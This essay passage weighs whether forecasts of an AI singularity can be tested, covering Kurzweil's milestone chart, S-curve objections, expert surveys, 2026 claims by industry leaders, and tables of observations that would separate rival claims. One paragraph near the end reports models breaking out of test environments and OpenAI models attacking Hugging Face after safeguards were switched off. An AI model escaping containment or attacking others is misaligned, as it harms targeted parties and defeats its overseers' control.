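A more serious problem is that some forecasts can't be refuted. The claim that there will one day be an intelligence explosion has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can refute it. Nor can waiting prove that there will never be one. A forecast of an intelligence explosion by 2045 can be tested, because it will be wrong if none has happened by then. The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whose 2017 book calls the singularity a myth, complains that its advocates treat what is conceivable as though it were established.

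Some early claims about the singularity could not be tested. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge argued in 1983 that we could be more certain of the singularity than of the process that would cause it, which he considered unpredictable and unimportant. No development in chips or software could have counted against that claim, but ten years later he gave dates and causes.

Chalmers's condition "absent defeaters" leaves a loophole, because if no intelligence explosion comes, a defender can blame a defeater such as a war or a ban. But if research continued without interference and the gains still ran out, his argument would have failed.

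Other forecasters give probabilities, which a single outcome can't refute. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 10%. If such a system exists by then, the result favours Clark's forecast by 6 to 1 (60% to 10%), and if not, it favours the sceptic's by only 2.25 to 1 (90% to 40%). Only a series of such forecasts could show which of them is the better judge.

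Fisher and Severini argue that the deepest disagreements about AI's future are philosophical. One is whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate, and they say that no answer to it can be scientifically proved. That is too pessimistic, because researchers can measure whether software efficiency doubles faster as AI does more of the work. No measurement made in 2026 can prove what will happen in 2045, but this one should change how likely we think an intelligence explosion is.

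### Religion and self-interest

The philosopher John Gray has said that the singularity "echoes apocalyptic myths in which history is about to be interrupted". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In Jewish and Christian apocalypses, a corrupt world ends and the faithful live on in purified bodies in a perfect one. Moravec and Kurzweil expect human minds to leave their biological bodies for machines.

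Kurzweil has said many things these critics can cite. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the singularity our "destiny" and predicting that intelligence will spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe. He also answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

The resemblance doesn't settle whether the forecast is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, and the daydream isn't evidence for or against it.

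But the comparison does give a reason to put little weight on the number and confidence of believers, because people who fear death have a motive to accept a promise of immortality on thin grounds. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot's chapter "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" (2012) is about this hope of surviving as software. Someone can reject the hope and still expect AI to speed up AI research, since neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's depends on anyone living forever.

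The complaint about self-interest applies most directly to company executives. Clark said at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) meetings in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* notes that Anthropic was then reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could reach two trillion dollars. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, says that Musk and the AI companies are talking nonsense "just to keep the hype afloat".

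A person's stake in a claim is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't reliably predict what they will say. Few companies profit more from enthusiasm about AI than the chip maker Nvidia, yet The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Sceptics can have stakes too, as Marcus does through his bet about what AI will be able to do. Stakes matter most where outsiders have to take a company's word, as they do for the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

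Fisher and Severini argue that people who think transformative AI is inevitable feel pressure to build it first. If so, belief in the forecast may help make it true, much as chip companies helped sustain Moore's law by planning around it.

### Kurzweil's milestone chart

Kurzweil's main answer to the charge that the singularity is a matter of faith is his law of accelerating returns. He accepts that progress in each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new technology then takes over and improves faster. Fisher and Severini quote his phrase for this pattern, "a cascade of S-curves". Kurzweil traces it back through human technology and biological evolution to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

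His best-known evidence is a chart of milestones, such as the origin of life and the invention of the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks toward the present.

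The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early milestones were arbitrary. Kurzweil responded by plotting lists from 15 other sources, and the events on them also fell close to a straight line. This answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but all the lists share a bias, because people know more about recent events and find them more important. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that the acceleration may be an illusion that arises because we remember the recent and distant past differently.

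Suppose a historian chooses one milestone from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago:

| Years before the present | Years until the next milestone |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |

These points fall on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, even though the historian only tends to choose more events from recent times. A historian with the same tendency in 1026 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1026. Kevin Kelly objected in 2006 that a chart built this way shows the singularity happening "now" whenever someone draws it.

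The axes also restrict where the points can go. A milestone from 100 years ago can't have a 1,000-year gap after it, because the next milestone on the list has already happened. Gaps near the present therefore have to be short, whether or not progress is accelerating.

The chart can't support the date of 2045 either. A milestone from 100,000 years ago happened 100,019 years before 2045, and the 19-year difference is far too small to see on the chart. The chart covers billions of years, and nearly all of it would look the same whether the singularity were due in 2026, 2045 or 2145.

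Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, has used the milestones to argue against Kurzweil. In 2021, he wrote that the exponential trend implied five milestones in the previous 20 years as important as the transistor or nuclear energy, and that none had occurred. But his count also depends on judgement, since someone else might include the smartphone or the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

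The economist Robert Gordon uses measured economic growth, which is less subjective evidence. Growth slowed around 1970 and again after the financial crisis of 2008, and he sees no sign in the data of a coming singularity. The slowdowns are evidence against Kurzweil's claim that technology as a whole keeps accelerating, though official figures miss some of the value of new products. They barely test Good's version, because machines did hardly any of the research in those years.

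### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Modis's main objection, that apparent exponentials are the lower parts of S-curves, is hard to check early on. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000. When an exponential with the same start and nearly the same initial growth rate has reached x, the standard S-curve has reached:

1,000x / (999 + x)

If the exponential doubles every year, the two compare as follows:

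| Years | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 6.6 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 13.3 | 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

If each measurement could be wrong by 10%, more than six years of data would barely separate the curves, but three more years would make the difference obvious.

Early data don't show how high the ceiling is either. Raising it from 1,000 to 100,000 would delay the levelling off by six to seven years and make almost no difference before then. Modis could therefore be right about the shape of the curve and Kurzweil right about everything that happens in the next two decades. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil also sees the dispute as being about how long the curves take to flatten.

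Kurzweil's forecast depends on each new technology arriving on time, which a past trend can't guarantee. His law is testable only if he says how long a delay would refute it. Otherwise, he can treat any slowdown as the flat top of one technology's curve just before the next begins.

Modis's method has also failed on internet adoption, which is easier to forecast than AI because it can't exceed 100% of the population, while nobody knows the ceiling for AI. In 2005, he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% in early 2025 and still rising, though they note that Modis had offered his figure only as an illustration.

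A feeling that the curve is about to shoot upwards does not help decide between competing forecasts. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in any ten-year period. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that on an exponential curve, the path ahead always looks impossibly steep and the path behind always looks flat. Hofstadter and Modis both criticised Kurzweil for writing about the "knee" of an exponential curve, because the position of the bend depends on the graph's scale.

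### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts of runaway progress are older than computers. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams worked out a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended it to human thought. In 1909, he predicted that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
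|---|---|
| Adams, 1909: progress becomes practically infinite by 2025 | Failed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century is more likely than not | Did not happen |
| Hofstadter, 1979: only a generally intelligent program will beat everyone at chess | Failed in 1997 |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 | Open |
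| Musk: AGI by 2025 | Failed, according to Marcus |

Good's failed prediction is less damaging than Adams's because Good said only that the machine was more likely than not, but it still suggests that he underestimated the difficulty. Moravec predicted hardware, which he could extrapolate from a long series of prices, better than anyone in the table predicted general intelligence.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that a chess program would need broad intelligence to play better than every human, but Deep Blue did so by search. He changed his mind about the singularity after ChatGPT, which shows that recent progress surprised an informed critic. The change doesn't mean that a dated forecast of his failed, and it isn't evidence that the progress will compound.

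A more recent example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. At the time, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to resist AI for at least several years. Epoch AI added a harder group, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of its problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in September 2026, less than two years after Tao's forecast.

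Enthusiasts have mostly been wrong about when general intelligence would arrive, and sceptics about how long particular tasks would remain beyond machines. Both mistakes are easy to make if you expect abilities to arrive together. An enthusiast sees a machine excel at one hard task and expects the rest to follow soon, while a sceptic sees how much machines still can't do and concludes that the hard task must be far away. Scores on a difficult test are therefore poor evidence for a singularity, even when they rise much faster than experts expected.

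Clark has made several forecasts that can be checked soon. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, citing the Guardian, reports that in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026 he predicted that AI would work with people on a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize within 12 months, and that companies run entirely by AI would earn substantial revenue within 18. The forecast about companies is easier to check, provided that someone first defines "substantial" and decides how much human help is allowed. Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery, so someone else would have to judge whether it was worthy of the prize.

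### What experts think of the explosion argument

Katja Grace and colleagues asked authors from two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015 how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. They published the survey in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
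| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the machine learning researchers surveyed thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. If we treat the five possible answers as probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the average is about 43%. It would have been much lower if the researchers had seen the argument as religion in disguise. But they answered years before language models could write useful programs, and writing papers about machine learning teaches people little about how research speeds up or slows down.

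Newer surveys mostly ask when human-level AI will arrive, not whether a singularity will follow. Live Science cites a 2025 analysis of more than 8,000 predictions, in which some forecasters saw about a 50% chance of human-level AI within a few decades. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2035 and still think progress would stall soon afterwards.

The choice of respondents also affects the results. Polls by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013 gave a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and that people who take the subject seriously are more likely to reply. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied on expert opinion instead, but many of the experts may have got their opinions from Vinge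 and Kurzweil.

Betting markets avoid some of this because traders lose money when they are wrong, but the markets need questions that someone can settle. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that in July 2026, traders on Polymarket saw an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year. That question is easy to settle, but the answer wouldn't establish whether OpenAI had built AGI.

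### Did the singularity begin in 2026?

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in a podcast released on 25 July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) explains that he expects gradual change as AI takes on more research and coding, and that he was not claiming to have built AGI.

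This is closest to Kurzweil's smooth acceleration, but his singularity is a merger of people with machines, which hasn't happened. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was already past the "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. The phrase suggests Vinge's version, in which the future can't be predicted, but that version rules out confidently predicting a hugely positive result.

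Musk has come closest to claiming that Good's version of the singularity has arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 November he said superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. Two days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

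Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that AI meets Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities. It would be a spectacular result in one field, and a mathematician also worked on it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His example is good evidence against the claim that AI surpasses people at everything, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which requires only skill at designing AI.

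Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Marcus called this safer than what Altman and Musk said, and it is, because Hassabis claimed much less. Foothills come before a mountain, so he didn't claim that any definition of the singularity had been met. He also gave no date, so his statement could still hold after decades of slow progress.

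Of the four, only Clark set out a definition and evidence at length. In his IMF lecture, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he described the singularity as AI making science and technology progress so quickly that people struggle to keep up. He said that convincing evidence of its start had appeared that year. His examples include proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment.

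These examples show AI contributing to science, but Clark's definition requires science as a whole to speed up a great deal. He said that we should expect the pace to rise "in the coming years", and acknowledged that research productivity has been falling for half a century. His examples are therefore evidence of a possible cause, but he does not yet have evidence that the speedup has happened.

Clark's lecture also fits Vinge's version poorly, because he quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models and then used an economic model to look ahead to 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion, a rise of 43% in four years, or about 9.4% a year. To make this a test, Anthropic would have to say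 whether the figure includes inflation, because ordinary growth of 5% a year in cash terms would bring the economy to about $37 trillion. It would also have to state the conditions under which the forecast applies. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) says that the scenario assumes AI keeps improving, so slower growth would not necessarily count against it.

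Some people define the singularity as the point where AI escapes human control. TVN24 reports that Clark himself considers AI still under control, despite several incidents in which models broke out of test environments. Marcus agrees, noting that people could still shut the systems down and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards before its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Such incidents show that companies can lose control of particular systems, which is serious, but not that technological change as a whole is beyond control.

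None of the four statements meets Good's, Vinge's or Kurzweil's definition. Bostrom offers a possible defence, that people might not notice when they cross the line. In The Week's account, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller passes the point of no return while everything seems the same. He may be right, but if nothing looks different at the crossing, nobody has grounds for announcing it.

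### Predictions that would separate the claims

A useful test has to give different results depending on who is right. Another record on a mathematics exam would fit every version of the singularity and most of the sceptics' views as well. The following observations would do better:

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good: intelligence explosion | AI does most AI research, and software efficiency doubles in less and less time while staff and chips grow at a steady rate | AI does nearly all AI research for several years, and doublings take as long as before or longer |
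| Vinge: the future becomes unpredictable | Once AI far surpasses people, experts' five-year forecasts become much less accurate | Those forecasts stay as accurate as before; for his dates, no greater-than-human intelligence by the end of 2030 |
| Kurzweil: accelerating returns | Human-level AI by the end of 2029, and computing per dollar keeps rising on trend as new technologies replace old ones | No human-level AI by then, or computing per dollar stalls for a decade |
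| Clark: AI speeds up all of science | Approved drugs, new materials and other finished results arrive several times as fast as before 2026 | AI contributes to most papers, but finished results arrive at the old rate |

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI already has a formal test. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, in which judges question it in writing and take it for a person. They agreed on rules, so the bet will have a clear winner. Seth told Live Science that the Turing test measures human gullibility more than machine intelligence, so a win for Kurzweil might not persuade many critics.

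Good's claim can't be fully tested until AI does most of the research. Earlier evidence can show whether the feedback is getting stronger, but a weak result wouldn't refute him, because his argument starts from a machine that already designs better than people do.

Critics need to make risky predictions too, and several of their claims allow it:

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
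|---|---|---|
| Modis: growth follows an S-curve | Growth slows on the way to a ceiling that he named in advance | AI passes the ceiling without slowing |
| Marcus: no singularity this decade | The decade ends with AI still failing most of his ten tasks | AI does all ten as well as the best people before then |
| Larger versions of present systems lack something essential | A named ability stays poor as training compute grows and the design stays the same | The ability improves with training compute alone |
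| Computing power limits AI research | AI labour grows tenfold on fixed hardware, and research hardly speeds up | Research speeds up nearly in proportion to the labour |

Marcus has done more than most critics to make his forecasts testable. He says superintelligence most likely won't arrive this decade, and his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage lists ten things that AI should be able to do if it matches the best humans. Live Science gives examples, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and drafting a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases. By Marcus's own count, AI could do no more than two of the ten in July 2026. An independent judge would make the count more convincing, since people could disagree about whether a screenplay is Oscar-calibre.

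He also cites companies that are rehiring after boasting that AI had replaced their staff. This is evidence against claims that AI can already do most jobs, but it wouldn't help us decide between Good's view and its rivals, because AI could transform AI research while employers in other fields still needed people.

A critic's claim that no machine will ever be truly intelligent, whatever it achieves, does not belong in the second table. No observation could count against it, just as none could count against the claim that a singularity will arrive one day.
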